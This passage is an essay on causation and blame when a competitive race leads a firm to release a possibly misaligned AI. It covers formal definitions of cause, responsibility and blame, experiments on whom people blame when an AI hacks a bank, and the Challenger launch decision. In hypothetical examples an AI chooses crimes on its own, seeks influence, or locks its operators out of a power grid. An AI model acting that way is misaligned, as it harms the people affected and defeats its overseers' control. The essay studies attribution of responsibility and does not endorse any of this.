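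This remedy's result for the race depends on what "normal" means, which the formal definition doesn't specify. If it means likely, a firm that stays out of an open market is very abnormal, so we should disregard the imagined case, and the manager's decision is no longer a cause. If it means what ought to happen, both firms keeping dangerous systems off the market is more normal than what happened, so the decision is still a cause.

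Other definitions have the same difficulty. *A Computationally Feasible Framework* also describes work by Beckers that builds on an older idea, in which a cause is a necessary member of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. S, N and M_A suffice for the catastrophe, but S and M_A alone don't, so the manager's decision is a cause. S, M_A and M_B also suffice, whatever the manager does, so the simple form of this test makes B's unused system a cause as well. The test needs a further condition about which firm actually released its system.

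### What A's restraint is worth

Even if the manager's decision was a cause, a better manager might not have made the world much safer. Suppose nobody knows whether either system is misaligned, and releasing either one carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If A holds back, there is an 80 percent chance that B releases its system instead, so the risk falls only to 8 percent. If something ended the race, neither firm would release and the risk would fall to zero, a reduction five times as large.

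To calculate the benefit of A's restraint, multiply the risk from B's system by the probability that B steps in, and subtract the result from the risk from A's system. If B's system carried a 5 percent risk, A's restraint would cut the danger from 10 percent to 4. If B's carried 15 percent, the danger would rise to 12. The break-even point is 12.5 percent. A manager who thinks the rival is somewhat more careless can therefore conclude that releasing a suspect system is safer. But B's manager may be reasoning the same way about A, and they can't both be right that the other firm is more dangerous.

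More rivals reduce the benefit of A's restraint further. If two firms are in B's position and each independently has an 80 percent chance of stepping in, the chance that at least one does is 96 percent. If only one of them then releases, A's restraint cuts the risk from 10 percent to 9.6 percent.

A rule that slowed the race without ending it could make A's restraint much more useful. If the rule lowered the probability of replacement from 0.8 to 0.2, A's restraint would cut the risk from 10 percent to 2. A might also lower the probability on its own, for example by publishing its safety team's findings, which would make it harder for B's manager to claim ignorance.

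Ending the race reduces the risk to zero only if A would not release without pressure. If there were a 30 percent chance that A's manager would release anyway, out of overconfidence or impatience, and B would still wait, ending the race would leave a risk of 3 percent, still much lower than the 8 percent left by A's restraint. But if the chance were 90 percent, the risk would be 9 percent, and A's restraint would reduce the risk more than ending the race would. People who disagree about whether to target competition or bad judgment may be disagreeing about how likely A is to release without pressure.

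These figures don't settle whether the manager may excuse the release by saying that B would have done the same anyway. That question is about fault, and the manager's release carries the same 10 percent risk whatever B would have done.

### Three firms that all release

Now suppose the market has room for three firms, and all of them release misaligned systems at about the same time. Any one of the systems could have caused the catastrophe on its own. No firm preempts another, because all three routes to the harm operate. Philosophers call this overdetermination. No single release is a but-for cause, since the other two would have been enough. On Halpern's 2015 definition, the three releases together are the cause, and each is only a part of it.

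Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines the degree of responsibility in such cases as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the action decisive. Each firm's release becomes decisive only if the other two hold back, so k is 2 and each firm's degree of responsibility is 1/3. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the election is won 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

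A degree of 1/3 does not mean that each firm bears a third of the responsibility. Degrees need not add up to 1, since the six voters in the close election each have a degree of 1, for a total of 6. The degree also falls as more firms behave badly. If ten firms had released instead of three, each would have a degree of 1/10, though each would have made the same decision on the same evidence. A court that used the degree to measure fault would therefore treat a firm more leniently because its competitors were also reckless.

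Firms may also contribute unequally. In Halpern's example, company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50, neither is a cause on its own, but the two together are. If it takes 80, Halpern's definition makes A the only cause, because A's pollution was enough by itself and B's was not. Halpern concedes that in law we would usually want to call B a contributing cause too. A small AI developer that adds to a danger a much larger one has already created is in B's position in the 80-kilogram case, so the definition would not count it as a cause.

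In the two-firm race, the pressure and A's misaligned system each have a degree of responsibility of 1. The manager's degree is also 1 if we may hold B's inaction fixed. Otherwise it is 1/2, because something else, such as whether B's system is aligned, would have to change first. Chockler and Halpern raise the same question about Suzy. Her degree is 1 if it is legitimate to imagine that Billy throws and somehow misses. If that is too unreasonable to consider, her degree is 1/2, because Billy would have to refrain from throwing before her throw became decisive.

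Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. They define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the person should have expected to bear before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If A's manager thought there was a 10 percent chance that the system was misaligned, and would be fully responsible if it was, the manager's degree of blame is also 1/10.

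One can also calculate blame from what a person should have believed. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who doesn't know about a drug's well-documented side effects. If the safety team's warning should have persuaded A's manager that the chance of misalignment was 50 percent, the degree of blame rises to 0.5, even if the manager ignored the warning. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, though they accept that both seem necessary for judging an act morally. The degree of blame therefore doesn't reflect the fact that the manager could have waited.

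### Singling out one cause

Under Halpern's definition, the disaster in this race has three causes of equal standing: the pressure, the manager's decision and the misalignment of A's system. People discussing a disaster usually want to name one cause as "the" cause. Philosophers call this causal selection, and they disagree about whether it has any principled basis.

In *Of the Law of Universal Causation*, a chapter of *A System of Logic*, John Stuart Mill argued that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that people pick out one of them in a "capricious manner", depending on what they want to talk about. If a chairman's casting vote decides a question, people may say that the chairman caused everything that followed. His vote did no more than any other vote on the winning side, but naming it is a way to stress his responsibility. On Mill's view,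 someone who blames A's manager for the catastrophe is stressing the manager's responsibility in the same way, and someone who blames the race is stressing a different condition.

Mill also noticed that people prefer to name recent events, rather than standing conditions, as causes. If a man eats a dish and dies, people blame the dish and forget his state of health, which mattered as much but had been there all along. The competitive pressure on A is a standing condition, while the release happened on a particular day. This may be one reason people overlook competition when they explain a disaster, but it is no evidence that competition contributed less.

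The legal philosophers Hart and Honoré thought that people follow principles when they select one condition as the cause. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, identifies two main principles in Hart and Honoré's work. People choose a condition that departs from the normal course of events, or a free and deliberate human act. When a house burns down, they blame a short circuit or a dropped cigarette, not the oxygen in the air. But what is normal depends on the setting. If a fire breaks out in a laboratory that takes care to exclude oxygen, the oxygen may well be the cause.

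In most markets, competition is like the oxygen in a house fire. It is always present, so people look for a less usual cause, and they find a misaligned system and a manager who ignored a warning. But suppose A and B had both signed an agreement to wait for each other's safety tests, and B broke it. B's haste would then be like oxygen in a laboratory that is meant to be free of it, and people would naturally name it as the cause, even if A's manager had felt the same pressure.

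The principle about deliberate acts fits A's manager poorly. In its strongest form, it concerns an act intended to bring about what then happens, and the manager didn't want a catastrophe. A saboteur who tampered with A's system would be a much clearer case, and courts give such acts special weight. To count as the cause, the manager's decision has to qualify as abnormal instead. It can qualify even if it is described as a mere failure to act, because Hart and Honoré counted omissions as causes when something that normally happens doesn't, as when someone drives in the dark without lights.

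Hart and Honoré disagree with Mill about whether choosing one condition as the cause reflects anything in the world. Lipton explains in *Causation Outside the Law* that they claimed the line between causes and mere conditions is often a matter of fact, not of legal policy. If so, "the manager caused it and the race was only the background" could be true. Summers reports that many legal scholars reject this. The legal scholar Jane Stapleton has called judges' appeals to common sense an "empty slogan", and critics complain that Hart and Honoré relied on their own feeling for English. Summers accepts that their method was weak but argues that later psychological experiments support both principles. This supports Hart and Honoré's account of how people talk, but it doesn't answer Mill. He would reply that people may follow a regular pattern when they choose a cause, even if the condition they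 choose did no more than the others.

In Hitchcock and Knobe's account, people ask what would have happened if things had gone more normally, so they tend to call something a cause when it was abnormal and a more normal alternative would have changed the outcome. "Normal" here combines what usually happens, what people ought to do and how machines should work into a single judgment. Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because abnormal things are usually the best things to change. A student who fails a test could truly say that she would have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the second thought is useful to her.

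Hitchcock and Knobe's account picks out the same two conditions in the race as Hart and Honoré's. The manager broke a norm of conduct, and the system failed to work as designed. Hitchcock and Knobe say people pick out such conditions because they want a remedy that will work in similar situations. That reason doesn't fit the race well, because replacing one reckless manager won't prevent much harm if a rival is nearly always ready to step in. On the earlier numbers, it lowers the risk from 10% to 8%. But they claim only that the habit generally leads people towards good remedies, so a race with ready replacements may be an exception.

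### When everybody ignores the warnings

The norm-based account is harder to defend if recklessness is common, because A's behavior stands out less as a cause when more firms behave the same way. Suppose that nine of the ten firms in an industry have released systems over the objections of their safety teams. A's manager did what managers in that industry usually do, so a person looking for something abnormal may pick the system as the cause instead of the decision, especially if the other firms' systems have so far done no harm.

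The replacement problem makes this worse. Hitchcock and Knobe describe a family of theories that deal with preemption by comparing what happened with a more normal version of events. Victim's death doesn't depend on Assassin's act, because Backup would have poisoned Victim anyway. But having a backup poisoner is abnormal, and in the more normal version without one, the death does depend on Assassin's act. If reckless firms are normal, however, Firm B belongs in the normal version of events too. B would then step in if A's manager held back, so the catastrophe doesn't depend on what the manager did. On these theories, the manager's decision might not be a cause at all, rather than just a less noticeable one.

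The natural reply is that "normal" can mean "permitted" or "right" as well as "common". A firm that ignores its safety team may be breaking the law or doing something wrong, however many others do it. An example from Hitchcock and Knobe supports this. A receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not, but the professors take them despite repeated reminders. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. People asked about the story agreed that the professor caused the problem, even though professors often took pens, and disagreed that the assistant did.

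This shows that a rule can outweigh a habit, but the pens are an easy case. The rule was explicit, everyone had been reminded of it, and the assistant was doing the same thing with permission, which gave a clear comparison. In the AI industry, a manager might face only a vague expectation of care and an internal policy that the firm can rewrite. Hitchcock and Knobe also suggest that people treat frequency as a rough guide to what is acceptable, because they assume that an option many people choose is unlikely to be very bad. If they are right, the norm itself may weaken as more firms break it. The reply works best when people still believe in a clear rule, such as a law requiring firms to resolve a safety team's objection before release.

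If people name the manager as the cause because they already think the manager did wrong, they can't then use that judgment to prove the wrongdoing. Halpern and Hitchcock's *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) builds judgments of normality into the formal definition, so that some causes rank above others. A manager at another AI firm and a relative of someone who died might well accept every rule of the race and still name different causes, because they rank normality differently. More investigation wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on what happened.

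### Causes as things someone can change

One way to avoid this dispute is to name as the cause whatever the person asking could change, as Collingwood did with the car on the hill. A's manager would then name the decision to ignore the warning. But this works less well when a rival is ready to release its own system, because the manager has complete control over A's release and, on the earlier numbers, very little control over whether a catastrophe happens.

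James Woodward developed the link between causes and change into a general theory, usually called interventionism. On this theory, one thing causes another, roughly, when changing the first would change the second. Hitchcock and Knobe illustrate the idea with a correlation between being beaten as a child and being violent as an adult. The correlation is enough to predict which children will become violent, but to know whether protecting them would help, we have to know whether the beatings cause the violence. Similarly, if firms with close rivals released more dangerous systems, the reason might be pressure, or it might be that crowded markets attract reckless managers. In the second case, slowing the race would leave those managers in charge.

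Woodward also considers whether a causal connection would survive a change in background conditions. In the two-firm race, pressure leads to a catastrophe whether or not A's manager heeds the warning, because if A doesn't release, B will. The connection between the manager's decision and the catastrophe is more fragile because it holds only if B stays out. This difference is close to what people mean when they call a danger structural. But the pressure's connection with the catastrophe is also fragile in a different respect, since the pressure would do no harm if both systems were aligned.

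Knobe argues in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* that probability alone doesn't determine which of these background conditions people imagine changing. In his example, Samantha's genes lead to her illiteracy only under a certain background condition. People are drawn to imagine that condition being different, and because the connection would then break, they are inclined to deny that her genes are the real cause. Knobe thinks value judgments about the background explain this. Someone who thinks B's readiness to release a dangerous system ought to be different will imagine B holding back, and will then see that the manager's decision mattered, but someone who accepts that readiness as a fact of business will imagine other changes, and may conclude that nothing the manager could have done would have mattered.

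## The bank-hacking experiments: whom people call the cause when an AI acts

Which condition people single out as the cause is partly a psychological question, so researchers can test claims about it by giving people a story and asking for ratings. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five such studies about an AI that robs a bank.

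In the basic story, a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Investigators find that a user, Henry Brown, had asked the system to "generate money quickly" but had said nothing about hacking. The AI considered various options and decided that breaking into bank accounts was the best one, so it was misaligned in the sense that it used means its user didn't intend.

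Fifty people read this story and rated Brown and the AI separately on scales from 0 to 100. The AI's average rating as a cause was 80.4 and Brown's was 42.2. Participants also blamed the AI more (78.4 against 45) and thought it was better able to foresee the losses (67.9 against 38.1). Carro and Lagnado then asked a version of the but-for question, which was how likely the theft would have been if one of the two had done nothing. The average answer was 16.1 without the AI and 38.3 without Brown.

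### Nearness, wrongdoing and intention

The AI might have received the higher ratings because it acted last, because it broke the law and Brown didn't, or because it meant to rob a bank and Brown didn't. Earlier experiments give some support to all three explanations.

Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, studied how people judge harm done by proxy. In one story, Adam instructs Ben to attack Veronica, and she dies of her injuries. Ninety participants attributed 58.4 percent of the causation to Ben, who carried out the attack, and 41.6 percent to Adam. Nearness in time explains only part of this difference. In another version, Veronica survives, but the attack damages her leg and she later dies in a fall. Participants gave both men slightly lower causal ratings when a later event like this came between the attack and the harm.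 In a larger study that also made the men's intentions clear, nearness had no detectable effect on causal ratings.

Breaking a rule can have a much larger effect on whom people call the cause. In an experiment reported in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, two office workers, Alice and Zoe, log in to a computer at the same moment and together produce an effect. When neither broke a rule, 81.5 percent of participants said that both were the cause. When company policy forbade Zoe to log in, 80.4 percent (74 of 92) named Zoe alone. If one worker logs in after the other, people tend to name the later one, but this tendency almost disappears when only the earlier one has broken a rule.

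In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) found that people rate intentional actions as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional actions or physical events. They found a similar effect for actions whose results the actor could foresee.

Carro and Lagnado's second study helps separate these explanations. About 160 new participants each read one of three versions. In one, Brown is a malicious user who tells the AI to infiltrate the bank's accounts. The AI still does the hacking, so it is nearest to the harm, but participants rated Brown's causal role at 82 and the AI's at 62.2. When Brown made the original vague request, they rated the AI at 79.5 and Brown at 50.9. So the higher rating went to whichever one had decided on the crime, even if the other carried it out.

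In the third version, the AI also chooses the goal. Brown only tells it about his political hopes, and it concludes that money would increase its own influence. The AI's rating was 78.1 and Brown's was 48, almost the same as when the AI chose only the means. If people reacted similarly to AI 2027, they might see Agent-4 as no more of a cause than a model that took a harmful shortcut without the goal of gaining power.

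The third study, with 160 participants, swapped the roles. When the AI told Brown to hack the bank and he did, Brown scored 84.4 and the AI 56.3. When the AI told him only to make money and he chose to hack, the AI scored 27.4 and Brown 92.7, compared with 79.5 for an AI that made the same choice in the second study. People seem to treat a human as more of a cause than an AI that does the same thing. Carro and Lagnado suggest that this is because a person can refuse an instruction, while an AI seems more like a mechanism that passes the instruction on. If so, the gap may shrink as people get used to AI systems that refuse requests.

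### Adding the developer

The fourth study most closely resembles a race. It added the AI's developer to the story, and each of the 159 participants read one of two versions.

In the race version, the developer's tests show before release that the AI can identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it. The developer releases it anyway, prioritizing speed to market to outpace competitors. Brown is again the malicious user who tells the AI to infiltrate the bank. In the untested version, the developer fails to run adequate security tests, which experts say could have revealed the problem. Brown makes the vague request and leaves the AI unsupervised while he goes grocery shopping.

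| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Version | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Race | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| Cause | Untested | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| Blame | Race | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| Blame | Untested | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| Able to foresee the harm | Race | 71.3 | 53.5 | 80.8 |
| Able to foresee the harm | Untested | 25.1 | 60.5 | 61.7 |
| Likelihood of the theft without this party | Race | 58.8 | 23.8 | 28.7 |
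| Likelihood of the theft without this party | Untested | 57.4 | 18.7 | 27.5 |

Participants rated the developer as a strong cause in both versions, although it had acted long before the theft and hadn't wanted it. In the race version, its causal rating was close to that of a man who had ordered a bank robbery. In the untested version, participants rated the developer slightly higher than the AI as a cause and clearly higher for blame.

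Carro and Lagnado take this as evidence against the "responsibility gap", the worry that people will hold no human responsible once a machine acts with enough autonomy. Participants could call the AI a major cause and still hold its maker responsible, because the ratings didn't have to add up to 100. In the race version, the three causal ratings add up to about 218. *Causes, Enablers and the Law* similarly reports that people assign more total blame when more actors are involved. A company may therefore gain little by blaming its model for a disaster.

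The company may gain more if people don't think about it at all. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports an experiment on AI systems that help decide which patients get treatment first. Participants who didn't mention the developer or user when explaining their judgments blamed the AI more. This is only a correlation, and people who already blamed the AI may have seen no reason to mention anyone else.

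The developer in the race version, which knew about the danger, got slightly lower ratings for cause and blame than the developer in the untested version, which hadn't tested properly. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. According to *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation*, people rate someone with relevant knowledge as more causal than an ignorant person who does the same thing, because they think of more ways the knowledgeable person could have prevented the harm. That would suggest a higher causal rating for the developer in the race version, and participants did think it was better able to foresee the theft. Perhaps people don't accept ignorance as an excuse when it comes from a failure to test. Or perhaps knowledge did raise the developer's rating, and the presence of a criminal user lowered it again.

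### How one party's wrongdoing changes another's rating

A criminal user could have this effect through causal superseding, in which one person's wrongdoing makes another person seem less of a cause. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) begins with an American case from 1870, *Carter v. Towne*. A man sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could get it, and the child was injured. The court decided that the seller was not the cause, because the mother and aunt had been negligent.

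In one experiment, Suzy and Billy arrive at an office at nine o'clock and set off a motion detector that responds only to two or more people. Suzy is supposed to be there. When Billy was also allowed to be there, participants' agreement that Suzy caused the alarm averaged 4.11 on a scale from 1 to 7. When Billy had orders to stay away, the average fell to 2.46, though Suzy did the same thing in both versions.

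Kominsky and colleagues explain this with Hitchcock and Knobe's idea that people compare what happened with a more normal version of events. If Billy had obeyed his orders, Suzy's arrival would not have set off the alarm, so her effect seems to depend on his misconduct. If this is right, the drop in her rating should disappear when one person is enough to trigger the detector. It did, with ratings of 4.62 when Billy was allowed in and 4.53 when he wasn't. In another experiment, superseding occurred even when the result was good, so it can't just be a way of excusing innocent people when something bad happens.

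This could explain why Brown's rating fell when Carro and Lagnado added the developer. With the vague request, his causal rating was 50.9 in the second study and 38.1 in the untested version, while the AI's rating didn't change significantly. Brown's request led to a theft only because the developer had failed to test its system, so people could easily imagine the same request doing no harm. One might have expected his rating to be higher in the untested version, because there he also neglected to watch the AI.

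But participants in the second study also read that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign, a detail missing from the fourth. In the first study, which mentioned neither the campaign nor the developer, Brown scored 42.2, only about four points more than in the untested version. Some of the apparent effect of adding the developer may therefore come from removing the campaign.

Brown's rating fell much further in the fifth study, which had no developer. Carro and Lagnado told another 160 participants that the AI had two parts, a language model that worked out the steps and an agentic tool that carried them out. With the vague request, the tool scored 78.4 as a cause, the language model 68.7 and Brown only 25. Describing the machine in more detail seems to make its user look less important. A lawyer defending a careless user of an AI system could take advantage of this.

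In the race version of the fourth study, adding the developer didn't lower Brown's causal rating, which was 82 without the developer and 85.7 with it. The developer's misconduct may make an ordinary user seem less of a cause, but there is no sign that it does so for a criminal.

### What the race version can't show

Carro and Lagnado never varied competitive pressure by itself. To measure its effect, they would have needed a version with the same test results, release and criminal user, but no competitors. Comparing the developer's two ratings doesn't isolate that effect either, because Brown is a criminal in one version and an ordinary user in the other.

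Competition could have affected the ratings in opposite directions. Some participants may have thought that a company under pressure deserved some sympathy, while others may have thought that it had put profit before safety. The reason for an act can affect how people judge its results. In an experiment Mark Alicke published in 1992, as The Psychologist recounts, people were more likely to blame a speeding driver for causing an accident if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine from his parents than if he wanted to hide an anniversary present.

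The participants also could not call competition the cause, because they could rate only Brown, the AI and the developer. A high rating for the developer doesn't mean they thought the race was unimportant.

Neither version describes a developer that knowingly releases a misaligned system. In the race version, the tests reveal a dangerous ability, but the AI uses it because a criminal tells it to, which is misuse. In the untested version, the AI chooses to commit a crime on its own, but the developer hasn't discovered the danger and the story includes no competitors. People might react differently to a company that saw signs of deception and released the model anyway.

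The harm in these experiments was a theft, and all the participants were from Britain or the United States. People may judge a company more harshly when its decision kills thousands, or they may look for larger causes.

### What people would probably say about a race

These experiments suggest that, in the case of the power company's grid, people would probably rate both the model and the developer's executives highly as causes, the model because it locked out its operators without being told to, and the executives because they read a warning and ignored it. The power company would probably rank lower if it seemed like an ordinary customer. As in the two-firm race, people would probably overlook the competition unless someone drew their attention to it.

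The executives might say that a rival would have released a similar model five weeks later. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) gives some reason to think people would then hold them less responsible. Participants read about a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship. They held a worker less responsible for the ship when more people in the village could have done the same job. But the outcomes in these experiments were all good, and people may be less willing to discount someone's part in a disaster.

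The hired killing suggests that people still see someone as a cause when he could have been replaced. Participants in Cheung and colleagues' last study thought that if Ben had refused, Adam would quite likely have found someone else (68.6 out of 100). They also thought the harm more likely to happen without Ben than without Adam, yet they rated Ben as more of a cause. Those who thought Ben easier to replace gave Adam higher ratings, but they didn't give Ben significantly lower ones. Participants who read Carro and Lagnado's race version gave Brown the highest causal rating of anyone, even though they thought the theft more likely than not to happen without him, perhaps because another criminal could have used the same AI.

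If people judged a race the same way, the rival's readiness would do little to excuse the executives. It might increase the blame for whoever started the race, as it did for Adam, but most races have no one in Adam's position. The nearest equivalent may be a leading company that speeds up knowing that others will follow. Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (2026), in *Responsibility for influencing others*, found that people assign more responsibility to those who can influence others, especially if they know they can.

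The motion detector case is comparable to an industry where several companies release dangerous systems, any one of which would be enough to cause a catastrophe. When one person was enough to set off the alarm, Billy's misconduct did not make Suzy seem less of a cause. Competitors' recklessness therefore might not make a company seem less of a cause either. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, however, each company's degree of responsibility falls as more companies release such systems.

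Studies disagree about how people divide responsibility between those who make a decision and those who carry it out. Cheung and colleagues found higher ratings for the person who carried out the attack, but *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) argues that people hold the decider more responsible. Its example is BP, which received more of the legal punishment than Halliburton, the contractor that planned and implemented BP's decisions. A release decision looks more like BP's case than a hired killing, so executives would probably get more of the blame than the engineers who put the model online.

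### Juries, voters and the truth

Ordinary judgments matter in court because jurors make them. Cheung and colleagues quote a British ruling that causation "must be decided as a properly instructed and reasonable jury would decide it". But their participants wanted a heavier punishment for the man who carried out the attack than for the man who ordered it, while criminal law doesn't treat the person who carries out a killing as more culpable for that reason alone. Jurors in an AI case might likewise focus on what the model did, unless the lawyers keep reminding them of the developer's decision.

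Voters' judgments could affect policy in a similar way. People who blame a bad company and a bad machine may support lawsuits and better testing but be less interested in an agreement that slows every company down. None of these experiments tested this, and someone can blame one company while also wanting to restrain its competitors.

The ratings don't show what actually made the difference. The cocaine in Alicke's story has no effect on how the car moves, and Billy's orders have no effect on what Suzy does to the motion detector. If "the cause" in law means what sensible people would call the cause, such judgments may be part of the answer to the legal question. But people who have read a short story about a company can't tell us whether the executives would have waited if their rival had been further behind, because that depends on how companies behave under pressure.

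## The Challenger launch: a known fault that came to seem normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers who worked on its booster rockets had advised against launching in such cold weather, but their own managers overruled them. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, commonly known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, to investigate. The commission took testimony from the people who made the decision, so its 1986 report is a detailed record of how an organization under pressure came to use a system it had reason to distrust.

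### How the joint worked

Morton Thiokol, a company with a plant in Utah, built the two boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each booster held its fuel in stacked steel cases. At each joint between cases, two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, kept the burning gas inside. A layer of putty protected the rings from the heat. When the rocket ignited, the rising pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap between the metal parts and seal it. The second ring was a backup.

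In 1977, a test showed that the metal parts bent away from each other under pressure, widening the gap just when the rings had to fill it. Engineers at Marshall called the design unacceptable and warned in one memo of "catastrophic failure". Thiokol doubted that the movement would cause serious problems. As the Commission recounts, NASA eventually accepted the joint with larger rings and a tighter fit.

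Cold weather made the fault more dangerous because cold rubber springs back slowly. Thiokol tested this in 1985 by squeezing a ring between metal plates and then moving the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes. In a real booster, the gap opened fully in about 0.6 seconds. The Commission estimated that the joints were as cold as 28°F when Challenger took off, and concluded that gas escaping through one of them destroyed the shuttle.

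### Four years of damaged rings

Hot gas was never meant to touch the rings, but it burned one on the shuttle's second flight. Worse damage followed on later flights, and each time NASA and Thiokol found a reason to keep flying.

| Flight | Damage | Reason for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | A first ring lost 0.053 inches of rubber | None recorded at the next flight's top-level review |
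| February 1984 | Gas burned first rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches, and a test ring sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985, at 53°F | Gas got past first rings, and heat reached a second ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the first ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas burned the second ring | Engineers blamed a weak leak test and strengthened it |

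Both organizations knew that the stronger leak test could blow holes in the putty by forcing air against the rings at high pressure, and that jets of hot gas came through those holes during launch. They kept the test because a weaker one could miss a ring that wasn't sealing.

NASA's paperwork also recorded the danger. In December 1982, Marshall stopped classifying the second ring as a reliable backup, acknowledging that the failure of one ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules didn't allow flying without a reliable backup, so headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, a week before the next flight. After the damage of April 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal requirement to deal with the problem before flying again. He then waived it for six flights in a row and, by his own account, for Challenger's last flight.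 The officials above him didn't know the constraint existed.

Some engineers were alarmed. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his company's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, that a similar failure in one of the joints between the cases could cost lives. Thiokol set up a team to fix the joint, but in October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report on the team's progress with "HELP!" Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had a solution. He later testified that he had said this to other members of the team but "not to the right people".

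### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters expected about 26°F at the scheduled launch time the next morning. The coldest previous launch, at 53°F, had left more soot behind a ring than any other launch. In a conference call that evening, Lund presented the engineers' advice not to launch below 53°F.

The engineers' evidence was incomplete. Boisjoly said the cold would move the joint "away from goodness" but couldn't say by how much, and somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. The managers compared only the flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear link between temperature and damage. When the Commission later included the flights without damage, the link was clearer. Rings in the joints between the cases had been damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

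If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest launches were all among the seven damaged ones. The stronger leak test might explain part of the pattern, because all four cold launches came after NASA introduced it for these joints. But even among the fifteen launches with that test, six of which had damage, the chance would be only about 1 in 90.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's advice, but that he wouldn't launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He reportedly asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the Commission that the quotation was out of context, but agreed that he might have used some of those words to make his objection.

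Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended the launch. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room had spoken in favor of launching.

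Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that a booster was ready to fly. That night he felt he had to prove that it wasn't, and he said "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". The engineers had the same difficulty as OpenBrain's safety team in AI 2027, which had worrying test results but no conclusive proof.

Shortly before midnight, Mulloy called Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, to warn him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering parts of the boosters. He didn't mention the argument with Thiokol, and neither Aldrich nor the launch director knew about it when Challenger took off. According to the Commission, nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call.

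### Where the pressure came from

NASA had promised that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and cheap, which required many flights. According to the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, NASA originally planned up to 60 a year and had lowered its target to 24 before the accident. The Commission found that nine flights in 1985 had already strained the program, and doubted that NASA could have managed the 15 scheduled for 1986. Managers said they needed $285.3 million for spare parts and other logistics, but budget cuts had removed $83.3 million of that. Technicians had to take 45 parts for Challenger from other shuttles.

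The shuttle also carried commercial satellites, and Europe's Ariane rocket was competing for the same customers. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) blamed Congress and the administration for expecting a reliable schedule at internationally competitive prices. The committee concluded that trying to become something like a business had led NASA to put productivity ahead of safety.

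Thiokol had competitors too. In 1973 it beat three other companies to the booster contract, worth an estimated $800 million, mainly because its bid was the cheapest. NASA's evaluators had ranked it last for design and development. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned that NASA might give the work to a competitor if Thiokol didn't fix the joint soon, so at that point competition gave Thiokol a reason to take the fault seriously. By January 1986, pleasing NASA meant agreeing to launch, and the Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position "in order to accommodate a major customer".

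After the accident, there were rumors that politicians had pushed for the launch so the crew could speak to the President during the State of the Union address. The Commission found no evidence of this, and everyone with a key role in the decision swore that no outsider had intervened. The pressure to launch was a standing condition, the kind of cause Mill thought people tend to overlook.

The schedule pressure on NASA also differed from the pressure in the two-firm race. If NASA had waited for a warmer day, no competitor would have launched Challenger that morning, and the crew would have lived at least until the next flight. The decision to launch therefore passes the but-for test. Whether the schedule passes is less certain, because managers who trusted the joint might have launched in the cold even with fewer flights to complete.

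### The joint or the managers?

One can blame the joint's design for the accident, as one might blame the model's misalignment for the grid failure, because a joint that closed under pressure would have held in the same launch on the same morning. But the design doesn't explain why NASA was still using the joint more than eight years after its own engineers first objected to it.

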